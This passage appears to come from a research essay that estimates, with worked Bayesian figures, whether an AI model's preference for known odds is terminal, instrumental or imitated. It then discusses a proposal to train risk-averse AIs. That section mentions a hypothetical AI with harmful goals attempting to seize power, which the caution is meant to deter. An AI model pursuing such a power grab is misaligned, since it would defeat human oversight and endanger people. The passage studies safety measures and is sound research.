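| It keeps its preference in a reworded dominated bet | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| It rates "for its own sake" highest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All three results, if they are independent | 0.336 | 0.006 | 0.105 |

An instrumental preference may persist after researchers remove an end, because they may have removed the wrong one. A preference that the model copied from people is more likely to persist, because it serves no end that researchers could remove.

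Suppose a model gives all three results. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the last row, whose figures add up to 0.447. The accounts were equally likely at the start, so the probability of each is now its share of that total. The terminal account has a probability of 0.336/0.447, or 75.2%. The instrumental account has 1.3% and imitation has 23.5%.

The reworded dominated bet best distinguishes the terminal account from imitation, because its result is more than twice as likely if the preference is terminal (0.7 against 0.3). The model's own rating adds little. The terminal account would have a probability of 71% without the rating, and 43% if the rating were the only evidence, not much more than the 33% it started with.

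Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the results are independent under each account, which could easily be false for models that imitate people. Among 1,000 such models, for example, 300 might recognise Ellsberg's problem however the researchers reword it, and so keep their preference in the reworded dominated bet. The same 300 may also be the ones that keep the preference after the researchers remove an end, and that then give the textbook reason for it. All three results would then occur in 300 of the 1,000 models, rather than the 105 implied by the calculation above, even if each separate figure in the table is correct.

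| How the results are related | Terminal | Instrumental | Imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent under every account | 75.2% | 1.3% | 23.5% |
| Imitating models that recognise the reworded bet give all three results | 52.3% | 0.9% | 46.7% |
| The results overlap as much as possible under every account | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Imitation as in the second row, and models with a terminal preference never miss more than one result | 24.6% | 1.5% | 73.9% |

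The last row shows an extreme case, in which no model with a terminal preference misses more than one of the three results. Of 1,000 such models, 200 miss the result about removing an end, 300 miss the one about the dominated bet and 400 miss the one about the rating. That makes 900 models that miss one result, and only 100 that give all three. With the same individual probabilities as before, the terminal account goes from being three times as likely as imitation to a third as likely.

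Repeated sessions can create the same problem. The result about removing an end favours the terminal account over imitation by 0.8 to 0.7, or 1.14 to 1. A researcher who ran that test ten times and counted each run as new evidence would raise that ratio to the tenth power and conclude that the evidence favoured the terminal account by 3.8 to 1. But a model that gives a textbook answer once will probably give it all ten times, so the other nine runs may add almost no evidence.

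The conclusion also depends on which accounts the researchers consider. Suppose they add a fourth account, that the model is making a mistake, and estimate that the three results would have probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 if it were true. If all four accounts start out equally likely, the probability of a terminal preference falls from 75% to 57%.

Researchers could replace the invented figures with measured ones by following Plunkett and colleagues. They could train some copies of a model on choices that favour known odds whatever else is at stake, and others on choices that favour known odds only when somebody will judge the outcome. They could then run all the tests on many such copies and count how often each combination of results occurs, instead of assuming that the results are independent. But preferences trained in this way may work differently from those a model picks up in ordinary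 training.

### Caution about money without valuing money

A proposal about risk shows why an instrumental preference can persist after an attempt to remove the end it serves. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests that companies train AI systems to be cautious about resources such as money and computing power. Such a system would rather have $40 for sure than an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is safety, because a system that turned out to have harmful goals might prefer a small, reliable payment for cooperating to a risky attempt to seize power.

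Forethought recommends training systems to approximate the formula

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*),

where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars and α measures its caution. Suppose α is 0.01 and the system starts with nothing. The $40 is worth 0.330 to it, while the even chance of $100 is worth half of 0.632, or 0.316, so it takes the $40. All the odds here are known, so its caution is about risk and not ambiguity.

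Forethought points out that the system need not value resources for their own sake. It might want money only because money helps it follow instructions, gain knowledge or make paperclips. Suppose a system wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and the price of wire rises as it buys more. With $40 it can make 330 paperclips, and with $100 it can make 632. Offered a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100, it takes the $40, because an even chance of 632 paperclips is worth only 316 on average. It is cautious only about money, so if somebody offers it paperclips directly, it will turn down a sure 330 for an even chance of 700.

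Giving this system money before it chooses would not show whether money is an end for it. The test would work on a man who needs exactly $40 for a train ticket, because he has no reason to play safe once he has the ticket. But under Forethought's formula, extra wealth reduces the value of both options by the same factor, so a system that already has $200 will still prefer another $40 to an even chance of another $100, even though money is only a means for it.

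The separate ticket in the tests with lamps could fail for the same reason. The ticket secures one chance of a prize, but a model that can use every further prize may still prefer the next bet to be safe. To remove the end that money serves, the researcher would have to make money useless to the system, for example by offering dollars it can never spend. If the system still insisted on the sure $40, the reason could not be that money helps it make paperclips.
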